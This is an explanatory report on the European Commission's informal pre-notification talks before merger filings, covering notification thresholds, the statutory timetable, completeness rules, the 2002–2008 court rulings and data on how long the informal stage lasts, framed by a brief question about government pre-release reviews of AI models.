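# Informal talks before EU merger filings, and whether AI release reviews would follow the same path

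## When the clock starts in an EU merger review

Companies planning a large merger in Europe must first get clearance from the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, which examines whether the deal would harm competition. The law gives the Commission a fixed number of working days to decide, but the count begins only when the companies file a complete formal notification. Before filing, the companies and the Commission hold informal, confidential talks, known as pre-notification, which have no deadline and can last many months. It is unclear how much of the real review takes place in these talks, out of public view. Governments have begun to test artificial intelligence models before release, and their informal talks with developers might also take review out of public view.

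Two legal texts govern the merger procedure. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the Merger Regulation, sets which deals companies must notify and how long the European Commission has to decide. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023) sets out the details, including the filing forms and the rules on when a filing takes effect. It replaced Regulation 802/2004 on 1 September 2023. The Commission clears over 90% of deals without conditions, according to *The 2023 Merger Simplification Package*, a brief by Commission staff (Sanchez Carrillo, Vanhollebeke and colleagues, 2023).

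### Which mergers must wait

The Merger Regulation covers "concentrations", meaning lasting changes in who controls a business. These include full mergers, purchases of control over another company, and joint ventures that operate as businesses in their own right. Whether the companies must notify a deal depends on their turnover, not on where they are based or whether the deal looks harmful. Under the main test in Article 1, the companies together must have worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have EU turnover above €250 million. For example, two American manufacturers that each sell €3 billion of goods worldwide and €300 million in the EU would have to notify their merger in Brussels, unless each made more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state.

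A second test covers deals that spread across several countries. The companies' combined worldwide turnover need only exceed €2.5 billion, but their combined turnover must also exceed €100 million in each of at least three member states. At least two of the companies must each have turnover above €25 million in each of those three states and above €100 million across the EU. The two-thirds exception applies again.

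Deals below the thresholds can still reach the Commission. Member states can refer them under Article 22, and the companies themselves can ask for a Commission review if at least three member states could otherwise examine the deal. The companies must make this request before any filing. Each of those member states then has 15 working days to object, after which silence counts as consent. Companies can also ask, before filing, for a national authority to take a case that would otherwise belong to the Commission. The Commission then has 25 working days to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the case goes to the national authority as the companies requested. The Merger Regulation therefore sets deadlines for handling these pre-filing requests, but none for talks about the merger itself.

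*Merger Control 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Van Bael & Bellis, notes that companies also have no deadline for filing (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, 2026). They file because the standstill obligation in Article 7 bars them from completing the merger until they have notified it and obtained clearance. A company that goes ahead anyway risks a fine of up to 10% of its total turnover, and the legal validity of the transaction then depends on the Commission's eventual decision.

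The exceptions to the ban are narrow. In a public takeover bid, the buyer may acquire the shares while the review is pending if it notifies without delay and does not vote them, unless the Commission allows it to vote to protect the value of its investment. Companies may also ask the Commission to lift the ban in a particular case. The Commission then weighs the harm from waiting against the threat to competition.

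The standstill obligation binds the companies whether or not the clock is running, on the first day of informal talks as well as in the last week of an in-depth investigation. Unclocked time, when a review is effectively under way but no statutory deadline is running, therefore also delays a merger.

### The statutory timetable

Phase I, the first review, begins on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. The Commission has 25 working days, which exclude weekends and its own holidays, to decide whether the deal raises "serious doubts". It gets 35 working days if a member state asks to take over the case or if the companies offer remedies, which are commitments such as selling a business. The Commission can clear the merger, with or without conditions, open an in-depth investigation (Phase II), or find that the deal falls outside the Merger Regulation. According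 to Elliott and colleagues, only 3% of all notified transactions have gone to Phase II, and companies withdrew another 2% before it could begin.

In Phase II the Commission has 90 working days to decide whether the merger would "significantly impede effective competition". If it still has concerns, it sends the companies a statement of objections, typically around working day 40, and gives them access to its file. The companies have until working day 65 to offer remedies.

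| Period | Working days | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, basic | 25 | Every notified merger |
| Phase I, longer | 35 | A member state asks for the case, or the companies offer remedies |
| Phase II, basic | 90 | Serious doubts remain after Phase I |
| Phase II, longer | 105 | The companies offer remedies on or after working day 55 |
| Further extension of Phase II | up to 20 in total | The companies ask for it by working day 15, or the Commission obtains their agreement |

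With every extension, the two phases add up to 160 working days, or at least 32 weeks. If a company fails to answer a request for information in time, the Commission can repeat the request as a formal decision. The clock then stops from the moment the first time limit ran out until the full answer arrives or the Commission tells the companies that it no longer needs the information. The Implementing Regulation sets no maximum length for this pause but allows it only after a failure on the companies' side, so the Commission cannot stop the clock merely because its officials need more time.

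If the Commission misses a deadline, Article 10(6) of the Merger Regulation treats the merger as cleared. The companies may then complete it, because Article 7 gives this presumption the same effect as a clearance decision. The Commission loses the power to block the deal or demand remedies within the ordinary procedure, which is one reason officials want to understand a case thoroughly before the clock starts.

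### A filing counts only when it is complete

The review timetable depends on when the notification takes effect. Under Article 5 of the Implementing Regulation, that is normally the day the Commission receives it. But if the information is incomplete "in any material respect", the Commission must tell the companies in writing without delay, and the notification takes effect only when the missing material arrives. This finding is called a declaration of incompleteness, and it means that Phase I has not begun, however many days have passed since the companies filed.

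Incorrect or misleading information counts as incomplete information. Even after a valid filing, if important facts change or new ones emerge that the companies knew or should have known, the Commission may move the filing's effective date to the day it learns of them. It can do so only if these facts could significantly affect its assessment.

A filing can easily fall short because Form CO, the standard form for notifying a merger, requires so much detail. The companies must describe every market the deal affects under all plausible definitions of that market, including definitions they reject. They must attach board minutes that discuss the deal, studies that assess it, and studies of the affected markets from the last two years. They must also describe the data they routinely collect, such as records of sales, bids and profit margins, in case the Commission wants to run its own economic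 analysis. Officials use the contact details in the filing to question customers and competitors. Under the form's instructions, giving a generic "info@" address instead of a named person's can make a notification incomplete.

Elliott and colleagues report that the finished document is often longer than 100 pages and, in complicated cases, exceeds 1,000 without its annexes. They say it takes more effort than filing under any other merger regime in the world. Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues estimated that the change to electronic filing would spare companies from printing and posting up to 20,000 pages in a single normal case.

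With a form of this size, whether a filing is complete is partly a matter of judgment. A careful filing can still leave out a market definition that an official finds plausible. The Commission also has an interest in the judgment, because it decides whether the deadline has started to run and then has to meet it. Companies have reason to be accurate as well as thorough, because the Commission can fine them up to 1% of their turnover for misleading information. Elliott and colleagues list fines of €110 million for Facebook, over its purchase of WhatsApp, and €52 million for General Electric.

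### Pre-notification, step by step

Companies deal with this risk by showing the Commission a draft of their filing before they submit it. The main guidance on how to do so is *Best Practices on the conduct of EC merger control proceedings* (2004), from DG Competition, the Commission's competition department. It came out a few months before the Merger Regulation began to apply, and the current Form CO still refers companies to it.

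DG Competition gave several purposes for the talks. The companies and officials can settle legal questions, such as whether the Commission has jurisdiction, and agree how much information the notification must contain. They can also keep the filing from being declared incomplete. In the department's experience, companies whose filings were incomplete had usually had little or no prior contact with it. Finally, they can prepare the investigation by identifying "key issues and possible competition concerns" early. Working out how a merger might harm competition is already part of reviewing it, so as early as 2004 the informal stage described in the official guidance went beyond checking paperwork.

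Companies first ask for a case team, the officials who will handle the merger. They now do this through a standard form on the Commission's website. The Best Practices ask for a short memorandum with the language of the case, the background to the deal, the sectors and markets it concerns, and its likely effect on competition. Once they have a team, the companies often send a longer briefing paper and discuss it with the officials in calls or meetings. DG Competition wants papers at least three working days before a meeting. It also prefers companies to bring people from the business who can explain how the markets work, as well as lawyers.

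Companies then submit drafts of Form CO. The case team normally takes five working days to read a draft and comment on whether it is adequate, or longer if there is a lot of material. Companies can use the draft to request waivers, which let them leave out information that they cannot reasonably obtain or that the Commission does not need. Officials normally take five working days to answer these requests too. Even if it grants a waiver, the Commission may still demand the information after the filing.

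Between drafts, the case team asks the companies questions, and the answers go into the next version. DG Competition urges companies to be frank about every market the deal might affect, even where they think it does not. Officials can then test other market definitions early and are less likely to be surprised by competitors later. The number of rounds is not fixed. Reading three drafts at five working days each would take 15 working days, not counting the time the companies need to write their answers.

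The officials also ask for internal documents. DG Competition recommends that companies hand over board presentations, surveys and reports on the deal "as early as possible", because they show how managers see the market and the reasons for the merger. It also recommends presenting any claims that the merger would bring efficiencies early, because these take a long time to check. Form CO will require many of the internal documents anyway, but Elliott and colleagues report that the Commission often asks for far more, including key individuals' emails, even in cases that end in Phase I.

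The companies are not legally required to hand over anything before filing. The European Commission's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021), a summary of its procedures for an international network of competition authorities, lists no mandatory documents for this stage. In practice, a company that holds back a document the case team wants may wait longer for the team to approve its draft.

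Officials usually leave customers and competitors out of the talks. The Best Practices allow officials to contact other firms before the filing only in exceptional cases, when the deal is already public and the merging companies have had a chance to comment on the proposed contact.

Companies can also raise remedies before filing. Those that want a conditional clearance in Phase I must submit their remedies within 20 working days of filing, and the Merger Regulation reserves this route for problems that are easy to identify and fix. DG Competition offers comments on draft remedies before the formal offer and asks companies to make contact in good time. The Best Practices link these discussions to meetings during Phase I and Phase II, and contain no separate procedure for remedy talks before filing. But 20 working days is little time to choose a business to sell and draft binding terms, so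 companies that expect objections have good reason to discuss remedies before the clock starts.

The pre-notification stage ends when the case team considers the draft complete and tells the companies that they may file. Elliott and colleagues describe waiting for this go-ahead as standard practice. DG Competition still reserves the right to declare a notification incomplete, even after informally approving the draft. If officials find a gap after the filing, they may give the companies a day or two to fill it, unless the gap immediately hinders the investigation.

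Under the Best Practices, companies should preferably contact the Commission at least two weeks before they expect to file, and earlier in complex cases. The Commission repeated the two-week figure in 2021. Two weeks leaves time for one draft, one set of comments and a quick correction, which is enough for a simple case. Elliott and colleagues report that talks in more complex cases can last many months.

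Both sides hold the talks "in strict confidence", according to the Best Practices, and nothing said in the talks binds the Commission once the formal review begins. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission should offer companies the talks on request, and the introduction to Form CO calls them a voluntary service. A company may therefore file without them, but the Commission's 2021 summary called them "not mandatory but strongly recommended", and Elliott and colleagues found that they have become standard practice in nearly all cases. Companies take part because there is otherwise a real chance that the clock will not start.

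### Short forms and direct filing

The Commission has had a simplified procedure since 2000 for mergers that are unlikely to harm competition, and it widened the procedure in 2013 and again in September 2023. The companies fill in a Short Form CO, which since 2023 has consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions and tables. The Commission does not carry out a full survey of the market.

Several kinds of deal qualify by default. One is a joint venture with little or no business in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Another is a purchase that gives sole control of a business to a company that already shares control of it. Deals between companies with small market shares also qualify. The limit is a combined 20% where the companies compete, and 30% where one operates in a market that supplies the other's.

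Companies with a larger combined share, up to 50%, can still qualify if one of them is very small in the market where they compete. The test uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares. When firms with shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*, and the rise must stay below 150. A firm with 40% of a market would qualify when buying a rival with 1%, which raises the index by 80, but not a rival with 2%, which raises it by 160. In 2023 the Commission introduced a similar rule for markets that supply one another.

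The 2023 rules also contain flexibility clauses for deals just over the limits. For instance, at the companies' request, the Commission may apply the simplified procedure to competitors with a combined share of 20 to 25%, or to suppliers and customers with shares of 30 to 35%. It may also use the normal procedure for a deal that meets the criteria for the simplified one. Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues describe a list of safeguards, the circumstances in which this may happen. The list includes deals that would leave fewer than three competitors with shares above 5%, and deals that involve an important innovator. The law firm Clifford Chance's *EU merger regulation simplified procedure and filing forms* (2023) adds the example of a minority shareholding that links one of the companies to a competitor.

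A simplified filing has the same statutory period of 25 working days, but officials usually decide around working day 16. They have little reason to decide sooner, because member states have 15 working days to ask for the case to be referred to them. Talks before a simplified filing may take only a week or two.

The Commission advises companies to skip the talks and file directly in two situations, under what it calls "super-simplified" treatment. One is a joint venture whose activities are entirely outside the European Economic Area. The other is a deal between companies whose activities have no overlap and no vertical or conglomerate relationship, meaning that they do not compete, supply each other or sell related products. Officials have almost nothing to investigate in these cases, so companies have to provide little information on the form.

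Most deals now take one of these lighter routes. By Elliott and colleagues' count, just over 90% of the mergers the Commission approved in Phase I in 2025 went through the simplified procedure. Long pre-notification therefore mainly affects the remaining tenth and the few deals that go on to Phase II. Harm to competition is a serious possibility in both groups.

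## Why scrutiny moves ahead of a formal deadline

Companies that expect a difficult review rarely use their option to file as soon as they have signed the deal, decline further talks and leave the Commission to decide within the statutory period. Officials have strong reasons to do much of their work before that period starts, and companies usually have their own reasons to let them.

### What each side gains by waiting

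In an ordinary Phase I review, officials have 25 working days to question customers and competitors, study the answers and write a decision. If they miss the deadline, the merger counts as cleared. The European Court of Auditors checked a sample of merger reviews and found that the Commission had met the legal deadline in every one. But it also found that, because time was so short, officials relied heavily on data from the merging companies and had trouble verifying it in complex cases. Customers and competitors could not always answer in time, so the Commission sometimes had to decide without their views. The number of cases and the volume of data had grown, while staff numbers had stayed about the same.

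Talks before filing ease all of these pressures. An extra two weeks of talks has no legal consequence for the Commission, and the Commission can in effect require them by declaring a hasty filing incomplete.

Companies enter these talks mainly to improve their chances of avoiding Phase II, the in-depth investigation. *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation* (Cook, 2017) reports that these investigations routinely took 125 working days (the basic 90 plus the usual extensions) or more. Cook, a Brussels lawyer who advises merging companies, adds that it is hard to hold a large deal together through a long review. If thorough talks allow officials to clear the deal in Phase I, they can save time overall even though they delay the filing.

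Companies also want to be heard before officials make up their minds. The Commission often forms its first view of a merger early, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Economic evidence and analysis at the early stages of EU merger control*, a practitioner's blog post. In complex cases, the Commission's economists may ask for detailed records of sales, bids, prices and margins before the filing. Their modelling assumptions can decide the result, so a company that waits until the formal stage to object may be too late.

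Once talks begin, the companies depend on the goodwill of the case team. They can take an unreasonable request for information to senior officials or to the hearing officer, who deals with procedural disputes. Cook says companies do this only in exceptional circumstances and usually with limited success. The officials who made the request will also assess the merger, so most companies complain a little and then answer.

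Both sides also benefit from confidentiality. Cook reports that companies regularly approach the Commission before they announce a deal. They can still redesign or drop it then without rivals and investors knowing. Officials can raise a possible objection and later abandon it without having to explain why in public.

Sometimes, however, a company has good reason to file quickly. When two mergers affect the same market around the same time, the Commission gives priority to the one notified first. It assesses that merger against the market as it stands, and the later one as if the first had already gone through. In a market with four large firms, it would judge the first merger as a reduction from four to three and the second as a reduction from three to two, which is much harder to defend. A company that announced its deal first can therefore lose priority to a rival that files sooner. Cook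 notes that some companies in this position file as fast as they can, at the risk of annoying the case team and having the filing declared incomplete.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, two manufacturers plan to merge, and officials need 90 working days to reach a sound decision. Phase I allows 25. The companies can spend 65 days in talks before filing, or file immediately.

| Route | Informal talks | Phase I | Phase II | Total working days |
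|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk first, then file | 65 | 25 | none | 90 (18 weeks) |
| File at once, basic Phase II | none | 25 | 90 | 115 (23 weeks) |
| File at once, Phase II with usual extensions | none | 25 | 125 | 150 (30 weeks) |

If the companies file at once, officials will have done less than a third of their 90 days of work when Phase I ends. They cannot rule out serious doubts by then, so the Commission opens Phase II. Phase II adds steps of its own, such as the statement of objections and the companies' reply, and Cook found that decisions within even its basic 90 days had almost disappeared. The companies therefore prefer to talk first, which saves them between 5 and 12 weeks. Without the added steps, the two routes could in theory take equally long, because officials would finish their work on day 65 of Phase II and Article 10 of the Merger Regulation requires the Commission to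 clear a deal as soon as its doubts disappear.

If the companies filed at once, officials would have more days in total, but all of them would be subject to a deadline. If the companies talk first, the deadline covers only the last 25 days. If the work then needs 120 days instead of 90, officials can let the talks run 30 days longer, and the delay hurts the companies.

Customers and competitors might well prefer an immediate filing. Officials normally contact them only after the filing, so an immediate one would give them up to 115 working days to make their case instead of 25.

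The companies' preference depends on how fast officials work without a deadline. If officials worked at half speed during the talks, the first 65 days of work would take 130, and the whole review would last 155 working days, longer than either version of the immediate filing. The companies cannot know that pace in advance, and finding out later doesn't help them much because the time has already passed. After 65 days of talks, another ten still seem short compared with a Phase II of at least 90. The companies can make the same calculation ten days later, so talks can grow much longer than either side intended.

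### The court rulings of 2002 to 2008

These incentives have existed since the Merger Regulation first applied in 1990. The informal stage has grown, and a common explanation is that the EU's courts began to demand more evidence from the Commission.

In 2002 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled three decisions blocking mergers: *Airtours* in June, about package holidays, and *Schneider* and *Tetra Laval* in October, about electrical equipment and packaging. It had never annulled a merger prohibition before. According to WilmerHale's *After Three Losses, Super Mario Strikes Back*, the judges described a badly organised process in which officials compiled evidence carelessly and wrote decisions in haste. Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission's decisions vetoing Schneider/Legrand merger* (2002) reported that the judges found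 omissions in the economic analysis in *Schneider*.

The Commission blocked eight mergers while Mario Monti was competition commissioner, from 1999 to 2004. The court had overturned four of those decisions by the end of 2004, according to *Mario Monti's Legacy in EC Merger Control* (Levy, 2005). Monti concluded in October 2002 that the Commission's inquiries would have to be "more extensive and detailed than at present". In 2003 the Commission appointed its first chief economist for competition, and statistical analysis of mergers became more common and more complex.

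More detailed inquiries take more time. According to a commentary on the website of LESI (2024), an association of licensing professionals, the court's president, Bo Vesterdorf, told a French newspaper in November 2002 that the Commission lacked the resources to meet the court's standards, but that the court would still have to strike down defective decisions. Monti wanted longer deadlines for Phase II and looser time limits around notification, according to Agence Europe's *Mario Monti puts ongoing reforms regarding competition into perspective*. The 2004 Merger Regulation allowed Phase II to run up to 35 working days longer, but extended Phase I only from one month to 25 working days. Officials who wanted to do much more work and still finish in Phase I had to start before the filing.

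It is less clear that the courts had changed the law. The Commission appealed in *Tetra Laval*, arguing that the lower court had raised the standard of proof, but the Court of Justice disagreed in 2005. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2005), an American legal policy group, the ruling found that the lower court had merely pointed out that evidence must convincingly support a decision. Still, officials who had just lost three cases had good reason to collect more evidence.

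The next ruling concerned a merger that the Commission had approved in 2004, a joint venture combining the recorded music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann. Impala, an association of independent music companies, challenged the approval, and the Court of First Instance annulled it in July 2006. Brandenburger and Janssens (2007), in *The Impala Judgment*, note that the court had never before annulled an unconditional clearance. The Commission had to investigate again, although the deal had closed about two years earlier. In October 2007 it again approved the joint venture without conditions.

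The *Impala* judgment meant that the Commission could also lose in court for clearing a merger too lightly. In *The Analysis of Coordinated Effects in EU Merger Control*, Aigner, Budzinski and Christiansen called the new standard of proof ambitious and symmetric, meaning the same for clearances and prohibitions.

In July 2008 the Court of Justice set the *Impala* judgment aside. According to its press release (Court of Justice, 2008), the lower court had treated the Commission's provisional findings as established facts and had demanded too much proof from the merging companies. But the Court of Justice kept the symmetric standard, rejecting the companies' argument that the law presumes a merger harmless until the Commission proves otherwise.

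Cook takes the *Impala* rulings to mean that officials can no longer drop an issue that raises no concern without explaining why in the decision. But the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 10 July 2008* (2008) held that the Commission need not give precise reasons on points that are plainly irrelevant or secondary, because such a duty would be hard to reconcile with its short deadlines. Officials may still need information to establish that a point is secondary, but the 2008 ruling does not oblige them to write at length about every small market.

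Cook reports that by 2017 major decisions could exceed 500 pages, three to four times the usual length around 2001. Officials could not have gathered and analysed the material for such a decision within a deadline that had barely changed. The rulings therefore explain fairly well why the informal stage grew in difficult cases.

They explain much less about easy cases, and Cook makes two objections. The first is that talks have also lengthened in simplified cases, which made up over 70% of filings and in which the Commission does not write a reasoned decision. Part of that increase may be because the Commission began admitting somewhat harder deals to the simplified procedure in 2014. But the average time before a simplified filing had already risen from 46 to 58 days between 2005 and 2010.

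Cook also objects that the timing doesn't fit. The important rulings came in 2002 and 2006, but the informal stage kept growing until at least 2016, with no sign that the courts had become stricter. A delayed effect is possible, since the Commission's economists took time to build up their methods. But ten years would be a long delay, and the 2008 appeal had if anything made the Commission's task easier. Cook's figures for Phase II cases also show that the time before filing was already growing in the 1990s, before the court had annulled any prohibition.

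The growing caseload may explain some of the early increase. Companies notified 63 mergers in 1991 and 345 in 2000, according to Levy, and critics were already saying the Commission was short of staff. However, Cook's impression is that officials have, if anything, become faster at reading and answering drafts. He thinks talks last longer because officials ask for far more information before accepting a filing as complete.

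### Who causes the delay

Companies may themselves have lengthened the talks. Cook lists several complex mergers that the Commission cleared in Phase I after talks of about 200 days. He suspects the companies used the informal stage as a substitute for Phase II, and in some cases negotiated remedies there.

He doubts that this happened often enough to matter much. From 2011 to 2016 the Commission cleared 1,709 mergers in Phase I, only 69 of them (4%) with remedies. If all 69 had spent 200 days in talks and the others had averaged 75, the overall average would be 80 days, only five days higher than without those 69.

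Comparing with all 1,709 clearances may understate the effect. Mergers that need remedies go through the normal procedure, which covered roughly 30% of cases, or about 510 of these clearances. On the same assumptions, the 69 would raise the average for normal cases by about 17 days. The count also leaves out companies that talked at length and then obtained clearance without remedies, as Facebook did when it bought WhatsApp. Even so, the average for normal cases roughly doubled between 2000 and 2016, and companies' own choices are unlikely to explain most of that increase.

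DG Competition defends early talks as a way to make good use of a short formal period, and in its guidance calls them useful "even in seemingly non-problematic cases". It also observes that incomplete filings usually follow little or no prior contact. This may be because talks improve filings, or because officials, who judge whether a filing is complete, are stricter with companies that skipped the talks.

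Large companies accept much of this defence. The European Round Table for Industry's *EU Merger Control* (2021), a paper from an association of leading European companies, calls the informal stage a positive part of the procedure, particularly in complex cases. The talks bring out the real issues early and give both sides time to deal with them. The association's members agree that three or four months can be necessary in complex cases. They would even like officials to contact customers and competitors routinely during the talks, so that the merging companies learn sooner where the review is heading.

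Members of the European Round Table for Industry complain that pre-filing talks take three or four months even for simple mergers, which the Commission then clears in Phase I without remedies. They say officials spend this time on questions that could easily wait until after the filing. A short form can take as much work as a full one, because companies must still provide data on every plausible market. They must also produce organisation charts, document retention policies and large numbers of internal papers, some of which, the association says, officials never read. It contrasts this with the United States, where the authorities may ask for just as many documents but do not also require a long written analysis.

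Cook puts much of the blame on the rule about plausible markets, which gives officials a reason to ask about almost anything. He describes requests for full information on markets where the companies have small shares or hardly overlap. In his experience, some requests serve mainly to gain time, and companies often suspect that officials keep harmless issues open for leverage. He wants officials to say which harm they have in mind and what evidence would rule it out.

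Cook and the association both speak for companies hurt by these delays, and Cook concedes that nobody can measure how much effort goes into harmless issues. The auditors' findings suggest a more innocent reason for broad requests, which is that officials depend on the companies' own data and cannot easily verify it, so they want a lot of it. But the Commission has accepted part of the complaint. Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, said in a September 2020 speech that in some cases there was "really nothing to discuss" before the filing, according to the law firm White & Case (2021).

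The causes therefore seem to differ between hard and easy cases. In hard cases, officials need the time and companies often gain from giving it. In easy cases, there is no Phase II to avoid and no long decision to write, so the most likely cause is that officials lose nothing by asking for more information, while companies cannot safely refuse.

### Five conditions for the shift

Other kinds of review could produce the same incentives. Judging by the EU's experience, scrutiny is likely to move ahead of a formal deadline under five conditions.

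1. The firm may not proceed without clearance. If it could go ahead anyway, it would have little reason to sit through months of talks.
2. The reviewer decides when the file is complete. If the firm could start the clock simply by filing, the talks would last only as long as it wanted them to.
3. The deadline is short for the work. When officials can easily finish in the time allowed, they have little need to start early, which is why the Commission tells companies in the very simplest cases to file directly.
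4. A missed deadline favours the firm. Officials who lose the power to block a deal by being late will be careful about when the clock starts. They would worry less if the firm still had to wait for a decision after the deadline had passed.
5. Both sides gain from quiet. The firm keeps its plans from rivals, and officials can change their minds in private. A firm that needs an early filing date, as when a rival merger is close behind, has a reason to end the talks.

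## How long the informal stage lasts

The date when companies first contact the Commission is not public, so researchers approximate the length of pre-notification by counting the days from a merger's announcement to its filing. For mergers the Commission decided in Phase I, the average rose from 54 days in 2000 to 83 days in 2016. In 2025, companies that offered remedies in Phase I took about ten months.

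### Counting from announcement to filing

Three other starting dates would be more precise: the day the companies ask for a case team, the day they get one, and the day they send officials their first substantive paper. Outsiders generally do not know these dates. Cook thinks the first two would make little difference in simple cases, where companies usually get a case team within a couple of weeks of the announcement. Starting from the first paper would leave out the time companies spend writing it, which Cook includes because he wants to know how long companies must wait before they can file. The Commission might reasonably prefer the date of the first paper, since some companies write faster than others and officials rarely start serious work until a paper arrives.

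The usual count, from announcement to filing, overstates the length of the talks when companies put off contacting the Commission, as they may if they expect another approval to take longer. The advertising group Omnicom filed its purchase of a rival, Interpublic, ten months after announcing it. McDermott's *Q4 2025 EU and UK M&A news*, a law firm's newsletter, presents this as evidence that complicated deals need a lot of time in pre-notification. But the companies had obtained approval in several other jurisdictions by the time they filed. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the ten months the companies spent talking to the Commission and how much waiting for other authorities.

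Counting the days from announcement to filing understates the length of the talks when companies approach the Commission in confidence before they announce the deal. If they start talking 60 days before the announcement and file 40 days after it, the count is 40 days instead of 100. Cook found several mergers with a count of zero, because the companies announced and filed on the same day. He thinks these companies must have talked to officials beforehand, because he considers it virtually impossible to file without any earlier contact. In his experience, the count is more often too low than too high.

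The end of the talks is easier to date, because companies usually file almost as soon as the case team accepts their draft. However, some mergers are dropped during the talks. These have no filing date, so they cannot be included in the averages, however long the talks lasted.

These errors distort a trend only if they change over time. Cook sees no reason why they should have, but the law firm Linklaters is more cautious in *Pre-notification duration*, an analysis based on the same two dates. It found that the time before filing had grown by 50 to 100% in normal cases over about ten years, but acknowledged that companies were also taking longer after the announcement to prepare a well-developed filing. Some of the growth may therefore be drafting time, although companies may be drafting for longer because officials expect more from the form.

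### Cook's figures for 1990 to 2016

Cook's 2017 study is still the broadest count. For Phase I, he chose six years between 2000 and 2016 and found usable dates for 1,160 of the 1,857 decisions (62%). Coverage ranged from 48% in 2014 to 70% in 2016. The missing cases are mainly deals that the companies did not announce when they signed them. Phase II has far fewer decisions, so he looked at every year since 1990 and found dates for 131 of 202 cases.

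He excluded cases in which the companies filed within five days of the announcement or more than 300 days after it. The lower limit removes companies that had plainly talked to officials before announcing. The upper limit removes those that probably waited for other reasons, but it also removes any real talks that lasted more than 300 days. The upper limit therefore lowers the averages, and this effect grows as very long talks become more common.

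| Year of Phase I decision | All cases (days) | Normal procedure (days) | Simplified procedure (days) | Share of cases over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 54 | 53 | n/a | 11% |
| 2005 | 53 | 60 | 46 | 14% |
| 2010 | 71 | 81 | 58 | 24% |
| 2014 | 82 | 90 | 75 | 27% |
| 2015 | 69 | 90 | 58 | 21% |
| 2016 | 83 | 112 | 65 | 32% |

The average informal stage for normal cases more than doubled in 16 years. The overall average rose by about half, because a growing share of mergers went through the simplified procedure. Companies waited more than 100 days in 22 of the 196 cases from 2000 and in 80 of the 248 from 2016. The share of cases with the longest waits, between 150 and 300 days, rose from 5% to 14%.

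The Commission promised that its January 2014 reforms would shorten the talks, and Vestager said in March 2015 that they had done so for both normal and simplified cases. Cook's average for simplified cases fell in 2015, but his average for normal cases did not, and both rose in 2016. He has no figure for 2013, so his data cannot show whether talks became shorter in 2014.

The overall averages are probably a little too high. The overall average of 83 days for 2016 fits the separate averages for that year only if normal cases made up about 38% of the sample. They made up only 29% of the mergers notified that year, according to *Trends in Merger Investigations and Enforcement at the European Commission*, a report on 2010 to 2019 by the consultancy Cornerstone Research. At 29%, the overall average would be about 79 days.

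This also weakens Cook's observation that the share of cases with more than 100 days before filing was larger in 2016 than the share of normal cases, which would mean that some simplified cases also took that long. In his own sample, the share of long cases (32%) was probably smaller than the share of normal ones (38%). The two shares therefore do not prove that any simplified case took more than 100 days, though some very likely did, since simplified cases averaged 65 days.

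Average waits under both the normal and simplified procedures can also rise without any case taking longer, if the Commission moves cases from the normal procedure to the simplified one. Suppose two normal cases take 60 and 120 days and a simplified one takes 40. If the 60-day case moves to the simplified procedure, the normal average rises from 90 to 120 days and the simplified average from 40 to 50.

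The average for all three cases stays at 73 days, so the overall average is the better test. In Cook's data it rose from 53 days in 2005 to 83 in 2016, so companies did wait longer, although reclassification may have exaggerated the increases in the separate averages. The same caution applies to the 50 to 100% increase that Linklaters found, because it covers only normal cases. During the period Linklaters studied, the simplified share of all mergers rose from 63% to 76%, which probably left harder deals in the normal group.

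Cook gives the average time from announcement to filing and from announcement to decision for Phase II cases. Subtracting the first from the second gives the average time from filing to decision, including any suspensions.

| Year of notification | Before filing (days) | Filing to decision (days) | Total (days) | Share before filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | 54 | 152 | 206 | 26% |
| 1996–2000 | 74 | 156 | 230 | 32% |
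| 2001–2005 | 102 | 178 | 280 | 36% |
| 2006–2010 | 104 | 186 | 290 | 36% |
| 2011–2016 | 127 | 210 | 337 | 38% |

The whole process became 131 days longer, and 73 of those days were added before the filing. Most of this pre-filing growth had happened by 2005. After that, the formal period grew slightly more than the informal one, by 32 days compared with 25, as the Commission extended and suspended the Phase II clock more often.

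### Working days and calendar days

Cook compares these averages with the legal time limits, but his averages are in calendar days and the limits are in working days. The 25 working days of Phase I take five weeks, or 35 calendar days, and slightly more if there is a holiday. Some of his comparisons change considerably when both figures are in calendar days.

| Comparison | Cook's claim | In calendar days |
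|---|---|---|
| Time before filing against the basic Phase I period, all cases in 2016 | More than 3 times as long | 83 ÷ 35 = 2.4 times |
| The same, normal cases | No separate figure | 112 ÷ 35 = 3.2 times |
| The same, simplified cases | No separate figure | 65 ÷ 35 = 1.9 times |
| Time before filing against time on the clock, Phase II cases | Almost equal | 127 ÷ 210 = 0.6 |
| Basic statutory period as a share of the whole, Phase I cases | A quarter to a third | 35 ÷ 118 = 30% |
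| The same, Phase II cases | A quarter to a third | 161 ÷ 337 = 48% |

The claim that companies wait more than three times as long before filing as the law allows for Phase I is therefore true only of normal cases. In Phase II cases, the time before filing was about 60% of the time counted in the formal review.

Cook does not show his working, but he probably mixed the two units. The figure 83 is 3.3 times 25, and 127 is almost the same as 125, the number of working days he says a Phase II investigation routinely takes. The basic periods of Phase I and Phase II add up to 115 working days, about a third of 337.

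His tables match the corrected figures. A Phase I of 25 working days and a Phase II of 125 together take 30 weeks, or 210 calendar days, which is exactly the average time between filing and decision for 2011 to 2016. Cornerstone Research found similar durations from filing dates alone. Between 2010 and 2019, mergers that the Commission cleared in Phase II took an average of 139 business days without remedies and 154 with them, or roughly 195 and 216 calendar days.

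### Difficult cases since 2016

Later counts cover far fewer mergers. The law firm Dechert publishes the most regular one, which tracks what it calls significant investigations, meaning mergers that the Commission either clears in Phase I with remedies or takes to Phase II. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) counted 11 of them in 2025, a year with 384 filings. Like Cook, Dechert defines pre-notification as the time from announcement to filing.

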